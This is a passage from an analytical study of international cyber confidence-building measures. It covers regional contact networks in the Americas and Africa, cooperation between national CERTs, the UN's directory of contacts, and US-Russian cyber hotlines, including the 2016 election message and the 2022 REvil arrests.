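| 2018 | CBM 1 | Share cyber strategies, laws and policies | Wide; about 70 per cent of members do |
| 2018 | CBM 2 | Name a policy-level point of contact | Wide |
| 2019 | CBM 3 | Name a contact in the foreign ministry | Wide |
| 2019 | CBM 4 | Train officials in cyber diplomacy | Wide |
| 2019 | CBM 5 | Add cyber issues to diplomats' basic training | Limited |
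| 2019 | CBM 6 | Set up working groups, dialogues and agreements | Limited |
| 2022 | CBM 7 | Promote women's participation in decisions | Limited |
| 2022 | CBM 8 | Exchange views on how international law applies | Limited |
| 2022 | CBM 9 | Carry out the UN's eleven voluntary norms | Limited |
| 2022 | CBM 10 | Work with companies, academics and civil society | Limited |
| 2022 | CBM 11 | Write and share national scales of incident severity | None |

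Much of this list is about training and institutions, because many members were still building their cyber agencies when they joined the process. CBM 3 exists because some foreign ministries had considered the subject a technical matter that did not concern them. The OAS secretariat has trained more than 850 officials since 2017, and the contacts get priority on its courses.

CBM 2 includes a short script for emergencies. An official looks up the contact in the country from which the activity seems to come, telephones or writes, and says that they are invoking the measure. The official then describes the incident, asks for information and explains how urgent it is. The contact either answers at once or promises to look into it and, where appropriate, estimates how long that will take. The measure sets no fixed deadline for an answer. Members have agreed that such a call is not an accusation,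 since attackers often route their operations through third countries, but it signals that the caller considers the incident potentially relevant to national security.

By 2025 the directory held 84 policy contacts, 22 of them in foreign ministries. The secretariat tested the network in a table-top exercise in 2019 and regularly sends test messages. It reports consistently high response rates but gives no figure. Chile has told the UN that the contacts also handle real business, including requests for information on cyber attacks.

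The CSIRTAmericas network connects the incident response teams of OAS members so that they can exchange information on threats. Canada and the United States help fund it. Members now want a common version of the severity scale under CBM 11, and interface expects the network to play a central part in it. An agreed scale could in time support a notification threshold, but work on it had not begun by the end of 2025.

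#### Costa Rica, 2022

On 17 April 2022 the criminal gang Conti began an attack on the Costa Rican government that lasted more than two months. *LatAm in Focus*, from AS/COA, a business and policy organisation for the Americas, reports that the attack hit over 30 ministries, left public employees unpaid, halted trade and led to the cancellation of thousands of medical appointments. Costa Rica refused to pay the $10 million Conti demanded, and the attacks cost the country roughly $30 million a day.

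The gang stole about 672 gigabytes of data and leaked nearly all of it, according to *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency in May. On 31 May, attackers also broke into the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals.

interface presents the Conti campaign as a notable example of the OAS contact system in an incident. Its evidence is a joint paper by seven Latin American and Caribbean governments, which called the episode "a turning point for regional cybersecurity collaboration" because it showed how much timely information sharing mattered. That is a lesson that neighbours drew from the attack, and Costa Rica was not one of the seven. interface does not describe any message that passed through the directory, or what CSIRTAmericas sent to the Costa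 Rican team.

Most of the help on record for Costa Rica came from individual governments and a company. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft as assisting with the recovery. Israel and Spain are not members of the OAS. The US State Department also offered $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. The regional network was probably most useful for sharing technical details that other governments could use to look for the same intruders in their own systems.

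The directory could not have helped much in establishing who backed the gang, because it covers only OAS members. Conti had publicly sided with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so it was reasonable to wonder whether Moscow had encouraged the attack or could stop it. Russia was an OAS observer until the organization suspended it on 21 April 2022, four days after the attack began.

### The African Union and West Africa

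The African Union (AU) started with a treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which its members adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The Malabo Convention needed fifteen ratifications, and it entered into force only on 8 June 2023, after Mauritania provided the fifteenth.

The convention is a binding treaty, unlike the measures of the OSCE, the OAS and the ASEAN Regional Forum. Most of it concerns electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. To cooperate with each other, the parties undertake to encourage institutions that exchange information on threats, such as CERTs, and to use existing channels to respond to those threats. The convention creates no directory of contacts and no procedure for a state to consult another state it suspects of causing an incident. When it entered into force, it bound 15 of the AU's 55 members.

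In January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace. It takes a strict view of sovereignty, under which a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer systems on another's territory without authorisation, even if it causes no damage. The position is a useful transparency measure because it gives outside powers notice that African governments regard even silent pre-positioning as a violation.

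The OAS leaves each member to work out its own legal view, and those views differ. Brazil and Costa Rica, for instance, both treat sovereignty as a binding rule but disagree about which operations violate it. A single African text avoids such differences, at least in principle, but it does not give governments a contact to call when they find an intruder.

AfricaCERT, a non-profit association of incident response teams, partly fills the technical gap by training staff and running drills. Its members can warn each other about malicious code, but they can't speak for their governments. **Africa therefore has no continental channel for a cyber crisis between states.**

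In June 2020 Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency announced that it had foiled attacks by groups based in Egypt. The two countries were in a bitter dispute over Ethiopia's plan to start filling its new dam on the Blue Nile, and the agency said the attackers wanted to pressure Ethiopia over the dam. A discreet consultation is meant to let countries raise questions such as whether the groups were patriotic volunteers or worked for the Egyptian state. Both countries belonged to the AU, but it had no cyber contacts they could use.

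At the end of 2024, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted three cyber confidence-building measures, which interface calls the first dedicated set in any African region. Under them, members share documents on cyber security, name diplomatic and technical contacts, and raise awareness of threats. German and international partners supported two years of workshops, and a delegation travelled to Vienna to watch the OSCE's working group. ECOWAS put the measures in a directive, so the goals are legally binding, but each state chooses how to meet them.

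All twelve members named their contacts quickly. ECOWAS encourages them to use the same people as in the UN's directory, so small governments do not need a second set of officials. When interface published its study in December 2025, a web portal for the directory and shared documents did not yet exist, and ECOWAS had planned its first communications checks for late that year. The network has not been used in any known incident, and the Conti case is probably a better guide to how it is likely to be used than the dispute over the Nile. Neither ECOWAS's three measures nor the eleven in the Americas mention AI.

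### Which measures states carry out

interface is the main source for comparing these regions. Its researcher, Helene Pleil, examined six organisations and rated each measure by what states had visibly done. She separated actions that states link to a measure from those they take for their own reasons, such as passing a cyber security law. The possible ratings were widely implemented, implemented but not widely, not implemented, and too little data.

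Across the organisations, states have most often named contacts and shared their national strategies. They have done least where a measure requires something new, such as the severity scales in the Americas or the West African portal. Pleil attributes this to negotiators looking for words that everyone can accept and leaving the practical details for later. A measure with a definite product, like a name on a list, is then easier to carry out and monitor. Progress also depends on staff. The OSCE, the OAS and ECOWAS have secretariats with a mandate to advance the work, but the ASEAN Regional Forum has no such secretariat.

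As Pleil acknowledges, these ratings describe activity, not effect. She rates the West African directory "widely implemented" although nobody had yet sent it a test message. She gives the ASEAN Regional Forum's directory the same rating although seven participants are missing, and which seven are missing could matter more to a victim than the total. Contact lists may also rank highest partly because they are easy to count.

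In the ASEAN Regional Forum, as in the OSCE, the hardest problem with a crisis channel is getting states to answer, and another workshop won't make China, Russia or the United States more inclined to explain an operation. In the Americas and West Africa, many governments would gladly answer a neighbour but lack the staff to find out what happened. Training there is valuable in itself, not just as a substitute for a harder agreement, because a contact who can't get the logs read can't give a useful answer.

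The ASEAN Regional Forum also has members with small cyber agencies, so the difference is not absolute. At a UN debate in 2021, Singapore suggested that joint exercises could help states agree on minimum thresholds for cyber incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Confidence building measures (CBMs)* (2021). That reason for holding exercises applies to both kinds of region. No such threshold exists in any of the three regions, so each government still decides for itself which intrusions warrant a call.

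The smaller bodies also find agreement easier because some of the most difficult relationships are with states outside them. Cuba takes no part in the OAS, and Nicaragua left in 2023. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments had fallen out with their neighbours, withdrew from ECOWAS in January 2025, within weeks of its adopting the cyber measures. The remaining states named their contacts promptly, but a government in Benin or Côte d'Ivoire that suspected one of the three of involvement in an incident would need another channel to ask about it.

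## Contacts between technical teams and the UN directory

A government that shares no regional body with the state it suspects can still reach it in two ways. Its technical team can write to the other country's team, as such teams have done since around 1990. Since May 2024, its officials may also find a counterpart in a directory that the United Nations keeps for all its members. Contact between technical teams is how servers get switched off, and it has continued through some serious political disputes, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine damaged it. The UN directory now covers about two-thirds of the world's states, but governments' public comments about using it have mostly been complaints.

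### How one team asks another for help

A national CERT takes reports of intrusions from agencies and companies, works out how the attackers got in and warns others who may be exposed. Foreign teams also write to it when an attack seems to come from its country. Most CERTs have no police powers, so they have to persuade whoever runs a network to act. The US defence department funded the first CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, after a student's self-copying program clogged much of the early internet in November 1988.

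When a power company's substation computers send short messages to a rented server abroad, the national CERT looks up the server's address in a public register, which usually gives the hosting company and the country. It can complain to the hosting company. If the company doesn't respond, or if the attackers are using a dozen servers in the same country, the team writes to that country's CERT. It finds the telephone number and encryption key in a membership list, or already has them from an earlier case.

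The message contains indicators, such as the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, along with extracts from the company's logs. The logs must include exact times, because a hosting company may give the same address to different customers on consecutive days. The sender adds a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how widely they may share the information. British officials devised the labels in the early 2000s, and FIRST, the global association of response teams, now maintains them.

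| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients where they need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them can expect others to stop sending it information. A CERT that follows them cannot forward details marked red to the hosting company, and it must ask the sender before showing amber+strict material to a separate foreign ministry. A victim that labels its evidence too cautiously may therefore keep it from the people who could act on it.

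The sender then has to decide what to ask for. Switching the server off stops the messages but warns the intruder and may destroy evidence. Keeping it running under observation could reveal other victims, but the intruder stays connected for longer. If the victim's police want a copy of the disk to use in court, they normally need a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months.

The receiving team checks the evidence and contacts the hosting company, which can suspend the customer for breaking its terms of service, sometimes within hours. The victim's team may get a confirmation, an automatic ticket number or no reply. Silence is hard to interpret because the receiving team may be short of staff, doubt the evidence or have orders not to help.

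In July 2009, floods of traffic disabled government and bank websites in South Korea and the United States. Within days Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, called for a show of force against North Korea. South Korea's technical team asked its Asian counterparts for help, and Bkis, a Vietnamese security centre, traced the control servers to a master server in Britain. The British company that held the address then traced the traffic to a business partner in Miami. Bkis also said it had taken over two of the control servers to read their logs. Another victim could easily have mistaken this takeover for part of the attack.

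None of this ruled out North Korean involvement, and researchers later linked the software to a group that works for the North Korean government. The teams had taken about a week to find the machines, and finding a machine in Florida revealed very little about who controlled it.

### FIRST, APCERT and links between rivals

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) was founded in 1990, after a worm had spread through American research networks the previous autumn and the teams dealing with it had struggled to coordinate. It now connects several hundred government, company and university teams in more than a hundred countries. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, and one of them visits its offices. This gives members some basis for trusting email from teams they don't know. FIRST also runs mailing lists and an annual conference. It does not direct its members' work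 and cannot make one team answer another.

APCERT, founded in 2003, does a similar job for national and other leading teams in Asia and the Pacific. It counts "economies" instead of countries, which allows teams from both China and Taiwan to belong. Every year it runs a timed drill in which teams respond to an invented attack by analysing malicious files and contacting each other for help. The 2021 scenario involved deceptive emails to people working from home. The drills let duty officers practise writing to their counterparts in other capitals, even where their governments have no diplomatic relations.

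The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea signed their own memorandum in 2011 on helping each other with incidents that cross their borders. In 2012, Japan's government bought islands that China also claims, and attackers hit Japanese websites during the protests that followed. The three teams nevertheless began holding annual meetings in 2013.

Contacts between the American and Chinese teams have also produced results, at least by China's account. In June 2013, Huang Chengqing, the head of China's CNCERT, said that his team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of the year and had handled most of them promptly, except for a few that lacked sufficient proof. Four months earlier, Mandiant had publicly accused a Chinese army unit of stealing trade secrets. Huang had an interest in making China look cooperative, and his figures don't show how serious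 the cases were. Still, they suggest that the two teams were handling about two cases a week during a public dispute. Also in June 2013, the United States and Russia separately agreed to exchanges between their national teams.

### The norm that protects response teams

Technical teams can help a rival state only if that state believes they are not part of the attack. In 2015 a UN group of government experts proposed a norm that states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised response teams or use their own teams for "malicious international activity". The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report. The norm resembles the protection of medics in war, who must not be attacked and must not fight.

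The expert group also suggested that states might count their response teams as critical infrastructure, according to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. In 2021, a later group proposed that governments publicly declare that they would not use their teams for malicious purposes. The norm is voluntary, and although it prohibits harm to a team's systems, it does not clearly prohibit secretly reading the team's email. An intelligence service would find that email valuable because it shows which intrusions the victims have noticed.

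The second half of the norm is hard for outsiders to check, because many national teams belong to agencies that also spy. Russia's National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents is part of the FSB, the domestic security service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, and Canada's equivalent is also part of its signals intelligence agency. Japan's JPCERT, by contrast, is an independent non-profit organisation.

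It can make sense to house a CERT in an intelligence agency, whose staff often know the most about foreign intruders. But a foreign team that sends logs to such an agency may be telling a possible attacker what the victim has found. The sender can limit this risk by leaving out the victim's name and giving only enough detail to identify the server. Sending less, though, makes it easier for the other side to reply that the evidence is insufficient.

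### When relations break down

Incident responders often argue that technical channels keep working when political ones fail. Teams have a common interest in stopping criminals, and an engineer can ask for a server to be switched off without accusing anyone's government. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean meetings and the CNCERT caseload support this argument, as does the joint exercise that Thai and Cambodian responders attended three months after their armies fought.

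Technical contacts can sometimes also help when a government refuses to cooperate. In spring 2007, a dispute over a Soviet war memorial set off weeks of cyberattacks on Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. Russia refused Estonia's request for legal assistance. Estonia's CERT got help from teams in Finland, Germany and elsewhere, and from network operators who could filter traffic closer to its source. Much of the traffic came from hijacked computers outside Russia, so Estonia could reduce the attacks without Moscow's cooperation. It still could not establish what part, if any, the Russian government had played.

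In March 2022, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended all its member teams from Russia and Belarus over the war in Ukraine. Engineers there could still email colleagues abroad, but they no longer belonged to the organization meant to vouch for them. FIRST had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. FIRST is incorporated in the United States and has to obey American law, so its membership was never entirely independent of politics.

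The teams have also become involved in public accusations. In October 2025, CNCERT published technical evidence to support an accusation by China's security ministry that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. The American agency that houses the US national team has repeatedly joined the NSA in naming Chinese state hackers. Such announcements make it harder for either team to approach the other as a neutral colleague, though officials may regard making them as a proper part of defending their country.

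The claim therefore holds best for criminal attacks between states that are rivals but not at war. **It is much weaker for a suspected state operation, because a CERT can get traffic stopped but cannot speak for its government's intentions.** Even a team inside an intelligence service, which might know who planted the code, has little freedom to say so. In 2013 a UN expert group hoped that exchanges between CERTs would "support dialogue at political and policy levels". For that to happen, someone has to take the technical findings to a diplomat.

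### The UN's directory of contacts

The UN directory puts diplomats and technicians in the same list. The 2015 expert group had already proposed such a list. The work fell to an open-ended working group (OEWG), in which every UN member could take part and which met from 2021 to 2025. Russia describes the directory as its own initiative, although Digital Watch records that Chile and Singapore were also calling for a global list in December 2021. A year later Russia submitted a concept paper with contacts at two levels, diplomatic and technical, according to the PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*

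The finished directory follows that division. Under a draft circulated by the chair of the OEWG (2023), states could name an institution or a person at each level, with a telephone number and an email address. Participation would be voluntary, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would manage the list. Some governments had worried about cost, sovereignty and overlap with regional networks. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, credits a step-by-step approach with winning them over. States that resisted exercises and tests as separate measures accepted them once they were presented as ways of making the directory work.

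The disarmament office invited nominations on 8 January 2024 and launched the directory on 9 May, when 92 states had named contacts. By February 2025 there were 116 states with nearly 300 individual contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). A Russian delegate put the number of states at 125 in July 2026, which leaves out 68 of the UN's 193 members. Growth has slowed, with 24 states joining in the first nine months and nine in the next seventeen. Some of the missing states would like to join, including Kiribati, which said in July 2026 that it was still working to complete its nomination.

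CERT cooperation never became a separate UN measure, although Ghana, Colombia and Mexico explored the idea and Thailand supported it. The working group agreed on eight global CBMs, starting with the directory, and many delegations then wanted to carry out those eight before adding more. China and the United States were cautious about proposals for dedicated contacts in private companies, so AI developers have no entries in the directory.

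### Ping tests, a simulation and a template

In the UN's ping test, the disarmament office emails every contact and asks them to confirm within 24 hours that the message has arrived. It ran the first test in June 2024 and another that December. Katherine Prizeman of that office described the second as successful, but the public record includes no response rate.

A reply to a test message shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but not that this person could find out the same day whether a hosting company in the country is serving an attacker. Before the directory's launch, UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied other international contact lists and advised regularly asking governments for updates. By July 2026 Russia was complaining of "dead contacts" and wanted states to receive the test results. The Dominican Republic also asked for the response figures to be shared,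 arguing that listing a name doesn't guarantee that someone can answer at any hour. Publishing figures for each state would embarrass some small governments, but a victim would know which entries were worth trying.

In March 2025 the disarmament office, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union held the first simulation exercise. It aimed to teach contacts their roles and how to use the directory, and they could join in person or online. In July the working group's final report called for regular tests and exercises. A year later Canada said it supported holding a second simulation in autumn 2026.

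Officials who find the right contact still have to decide what to write. In December 2024 Indonesia suggested five fields for a standard message, which Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024) records:

- the subject of the incident
- a brief description
- what the sender has already done
- what it is asking for
- whom to call in an emergency

The disarmament office produced an example template in 2025, but the working group ended without agreeing on one. Thailand wants to add fields for urgency and confidentiality. Russia thinks the draft could work for diplomats but argues that technicians need precise data on the attack. Côte d'Ivoire has warned against any procedure that would slow an urgent message.

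Officials could probably settle these differences quickly, and a voluntary form need not satisfy everyone. A harder problem is that none of Indonesia's five fields is for the recipient to state whether its own government was responsible.

### Requests that annoy the recipient

In July 2026, the directory's members disagreed openly about its use. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript, Russia said certain capitals "simply ignore our requests for political reasons". It said the same countries accused others of cyber attacks without evidence. It also complained that some states had listed, instead of their national response teams, organisations or individuals with no authority to cooperate.

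Germany gave a different account later in the same meeting. It said that a state, which it did not name, kept sending it the same message even after Germany's cyber security agency had confirmed receipt and explained that the request needed a second authority. Germany called this neither a responsible nor a sincere use of the directory. Whether or not the two complaints concern the same correspondence, they show how one government can consider a message ignored when another believes it has answered.

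South Korea and the Pacific island states also asked for the directory to be used in good faith. Kiribati pointed out that in a small administration, every incoming message takes time from the few people who defend its networks. A hostile state could therefore keep a small team busy with requests that look proper. A limit on repeat messages might help, but it would have to let a victim write again if its first urgent request went unanswered.

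These complaints stem from a disagreement about what the directory is for. Russia presents it as a professional alternative to what it calls the "pernicious practice" of political attribution. Britain maintains that the directory does not affect a state's right to blame another publicly. According to the UN transcript of the previous day's meeting, Britain also holds that a victim may reasonably decide not to use the directory at all if an attack is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign. The EU sees the directory mainly as a tool for states that have no other contact with each other.

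The British position makes sense when the victim already knows who is responsible. In the first hours of an incident the victim often does not know, and asking through the directory could be worthwhile even if a denial is likely. A false denial does the victim little harm as long as it keeps investigating, and the greater risk is that the question reveals what the victim has found.

Direct ties have so far proved more useful in emergencies. The Dominican Republic, recalling a ransomware attack on public services in its region, told the UN that bilateral technical cooperation had been key. It said CBMs had helped build the trust for that cooperation but were tools of preventive diplomacy, not necessarily usable in real time. Tonga credited existing relationships for the rapid help it received when attackers hit its health system in 2025. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later jointly named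 those they held responsible, so technical help and public attribution can sometimes go together.

Germany described the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), direct CERT contacts and police cooperation as tested channels that the UN directory should not replace. These channels are less useful to Russia, whose teams FIRST suspended, and to small states that have few contacts. South Africa has asked governments to share success stories about help they received through the directory during an incident. A few detailed examples would show the directory's value better than a further rise in membership.

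### The directory's new home

The working group closed in July 2025 and handed the directory to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism on ICT security. UN members had discussed ICT security in temporary groups since 1998, and Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* calls the new body the first permanent forum of its kind. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July, with Egriselda López of El Salvador in the chair. The disarmament office still runs the directory.

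Permanence should make it easier to keep entries current, because that work no longer depends on renewing a temporary group's mandate. It does not settle who decides on improvements. Russia wants the directory to have its own agenda item or a special group, with decisions by consensus. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, reports that Russia also pressed for legally binding agreements and offered a programme of cyber exercises under UN auspices. The EU prefers to learn from use of the directory before expanding it, though it supports moving the directory into a wider UN portal.

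Two thematic groups, including one on capacity building, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Germany, Singapore and fourteen other states have been preparing a paper for that session on how CBMs work in practice. Vanuatu has asked for more basic guidance on which channel to use for which purpose. The same few Vanuatu officials must handle the directory, CERT contacts, regional arrangements and the round-the-clock network under the UN's cybercrime convention. Vanuatu's delegate said that confidence depends less on the number of channels than on "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

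## Cyber hotlines between the US and Russia and other rivals

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents. The only well-documented use came on 31 October 2016, when the United States wrote to Russia about interference in the American presidential election. Russia replied with a denial. In 2021 the two governments began talks about ransomware gangs. The talks contributed to arrests in Russia, but the invasion of Ukraine ended them a few weeks after the arrests. India and Pakistan used a military hotline to stop four days of fighting in May 2025, but no public agreement extends that hotline to cyber incidents.

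### The three links of 2013

The US-Russian talks began in February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States first proposed an exchange of military policy papers, a link between the two national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), and a way to send crisis messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A hotline was added later. Obama and Putin announced the result on 17 June 2013, and the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out who would talk to whom.

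| Link | Offices at each end | What it carries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT exchange | US-CERT, in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Technical indicators, on a continuing basis | Helping each side block malicious code that seems to come from the other's territory |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department and Russian defence ministry, both staffed around the clock | Formal written inquiries | Asking about an incident of national concern before anyone misreads it |
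| Voice line | White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Secure calls | Managing a crisis that a cyber incident has already caused |

If an American power company found unexplained code in its substations, US-CERT could send the address of the server involved to the Russian team as a routine matter. If the government suspected the Russian state, the State Department could ask a formal question through the risk reduction centres. The voice line was for a crisis in which forces were already going on alert. It ran through the existing leaders' hotline, so the officials could bring in the two presidents. The White House's description includes no deadline for replying and no threshold for notification.

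The agreement also created a working group on cyber threats, which first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. After Russia annexed Crimea a few months later, the United States suspended the commission to which the group belonged, but the links remained in place. Officials from both countries met in Geneva to review them in April 2016, when Russian intelligence officers were already inside the networks of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of Obama's party.

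### The message of 31 October 2016

Most senior American officials learned of the DNC intrusion from the Washington Post that June. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that they first took it for ordinary spying. They underestimated how hostile the operation was, whereas hotlines guard against the opposite mistake. In late July WikiLeaks published about 20,000 DNC emails, and officials began to see the operation as an attempt to influence the election.

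The hotline message was the last of at least five warnings. Secretary of State John Kerry raised the matter with his Russian counterpart in July, and CIA director John Brennan raised it with the head of Russia's FSB security service on 4 August. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a letter for Putin threatening serious economic consequences. Putin replied about a week later with what Rice described as "denial and obfuscation" and a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

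Also on 7 October, the American government publicly blamed Russia for the stolen emails. Somebody had also been scanning and probing the election systems of several US states, mostly from a Russian company's servers, but the government said it could not yet attribute this to the Russian state.

On 31 October, eight days before the vote, the United States wrote to Russia about both problems through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The press called this channel the "red phone", but it carries emails and attachments, according to NBC Philadelphia. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by VOA, reported that the senders used "a template designed for crisis communication". An American official gave NBC part of the text, which stated that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. The Senate committee's published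 report blacks out the passage it quotes from the message, so the public does not know whether the message threatened anything specific.

Russian officials had often objected that Washington did not raise such matters through official channels. Rice told the committee that using the line answered this objection and that she did not consider it escalatory. She also said that, in the American view, Obama had already delivered the message in September.

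The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. After its opening message, the United States sent further technical details about the malicious activity. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said some of it had also hit Russia.

Russian officials describe the exchange as a request for information that they answered in full. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, calls the first message "vaguely-worded" and says it repeated media reports. He says a more detailed message, with specific internet addresses, came in early 2017, and that Washington never followed up on Russia's reply. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged US Election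 Interference* (2018), Nikolai Murashov of Russia's national CERT offered to publish the correspondence if the Americans agreed, and said his centre had sent its "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump's inauguration.

That means the full answer came as much as 81 days after the first message. By then the election was over and Obama had expelled 35 Russian officials. If Khramov's dates are also right, Russia answered less than three weeks after it received something specific to check. A government that wants a quick answer therefore has to include its evidence in its first message.

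### Whether the warnings worked

Rice told the Senate committee that she saw no sign of further hacking before the election. WikiLeaks kept publishing emails, but she believed the Russians had already stolen those. Avril Haines, her deputy, thought Obama's warning to Putin helped stop Russia from manipulating the vote itself. Michael Daniel, who handled the American end of the voice line as cybersecurity coordinator, reported that the government detected no significant malicious activity on election day. In *Responding to Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Daniel (2018) also doubted that Russia could have secretly changed the result or had intended to. If he was right, the fact that nobody changed any votes is weak evidence that the warnings worked.

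The committee found that much Russian activity continued after the September warning. In October, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, were still looking for weaknesses in county election websites. Days before the vote, they sent more than a hundred emails with malicious software to Florida election officials. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity". Five Republican senators put their additional remarks under the harsher heading "Warnings Did Not Work".

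Very little of this evidence bears on the hotline message itself. According to a classified American report that The Intercept published in 2017, the GRU sent the emails to election officials on 31 October or 1 November, which may well have been before anyone in Moscow had passed the message on. The emails show that Obama's September warning had not stopped the GRU, but they don't show what the hotline message achieved. The release of more DNC emails on 6 November is some evidence that the message failed, though Russia might not have been able to stop WikiLeaks from publishing material it already held.

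### Correcting a mistake and deterring an act

The hotline may have failed in 2016 because Russia's interference was as deliberate as the attacks on Ukraine's grid. According to Steven Miller's history for the Stanley Center (2020), the American paper behind the 1963 hotline was titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation ...". By late October 2016 neither side was making that kind of mistake about the stolen emails, since both knew what Russia's officers had done.

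The scanning of election systems was different because the Americans did not know who was behind it. An honest answer would have helped them, and the 2013 agreement had set up the link for such questions. But Russia was also denying the email thefts, which the Americans were sure it had directed, so they had no reason to believe its denial about the scanning. When a government lies about one incident, its true denials about others become useless too, at least until the other side can check them.

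The more favourable reading is that the hotline worked, because it delivered a clear warning. This reading has some merit, since a warning can work without an honest reply. It has to reach the right people, be clearly from the other government and make sense to its recipients. The risk reduction centres provided an authentic message and a written record, and nobody could complain that the warning had come through the wrong channel.

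It is more doubtful that the warning was clear. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016) notes that a senior American intelligence official described the message to NBC as muddled. A reference to the law of armed conflict might be a threat of force or only a restatement of the American legal position. Rice said that Obama had deliberately left the consequences vague in September to suggest a range of possible responses. The administration had also decided not to punish Russia before the election, partly because it feared provoking something worse. If Russian leaders guessed this, a better hotline would not have made the threat more convincing.

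A hotline can correct a sender's misunderstanding only if the recipient knows something the sender doesn't and wants to share it. Speed matters a great deal because the answer is most useful before the sender acts on its mistake. To deter an intended act, the sender has to convince the recipient that the consequences would outweigh the benefits. This doesn't require a reply, but it depends on whether the sender can and will carry out its threat.

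The 2016 message combined evidence about the scanning and a question with a warning, which made it easier to evade. Russia could treat the warning as a technical query, reply that it had found no connection, and later present itself as the cooperative side. This would have been harder if the US had sent the warning separately. The hotline delivered the message, but using it probably had little influence on what Russia did next, since Putin had already heard the same thing from Obama in person.

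### Putin's offer, the expert talks and the REvil arrests

On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the American presidential election, Putin proposed regular talks between the two governments' cyber officials and continued use of the 2013 links. He also proposed an agreement on preventing cyber incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and mutual guarantees not to interfere in each other's affairs, including elections. The Trump administration did not take up the offer. In October the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over attacks that included NotPetya, and John Demers, the assistant attorney general, dismissed Putin's proposal as propaganda.

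The comparison with 1972 had a weakness, because Russia denied responsibility for the cyber incidents that the Americans cared about most. When two warships nearly collided, both captains knew which navies were involved, and the two sides could argue at the annual review about who had broken the rules.

The American and Russian governments could discuss attacks by criminal gangs without either admitting any wrongdoing. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast. At their summit in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen sectors that he said should be off limits to attack, and they agreed that experts would continue the discussion. On 2 July the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, affecting as many as 1,500 businesses. A week later Biden telephoned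 Putin and asked him to act against gangs on Russian soil. Biden told reporters that the two governments now had a regular way of telling each other about such attacks.

This produced few visible results for months. The FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said in September that he saw no indication of a Russian crackdown. Then, on 14 January 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to fourteen suspected REvil members, acting on information from the United States. An American official said one of those detained was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

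The REvil arrests are the best result that any US–Russian cyber channel has publicly produced, but they came 28 weeks after the Kaseya attack. That is reasonable for a criminal investigation but far too slow for a crisis. REvil was also no longer a major threat by then, because an operation by several governments had knocked its servers offline in October. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites on the day the arrests were announced. Some observers saw the arrests as a bargaining move, meant to show Washington the kind of help it stood to lose.

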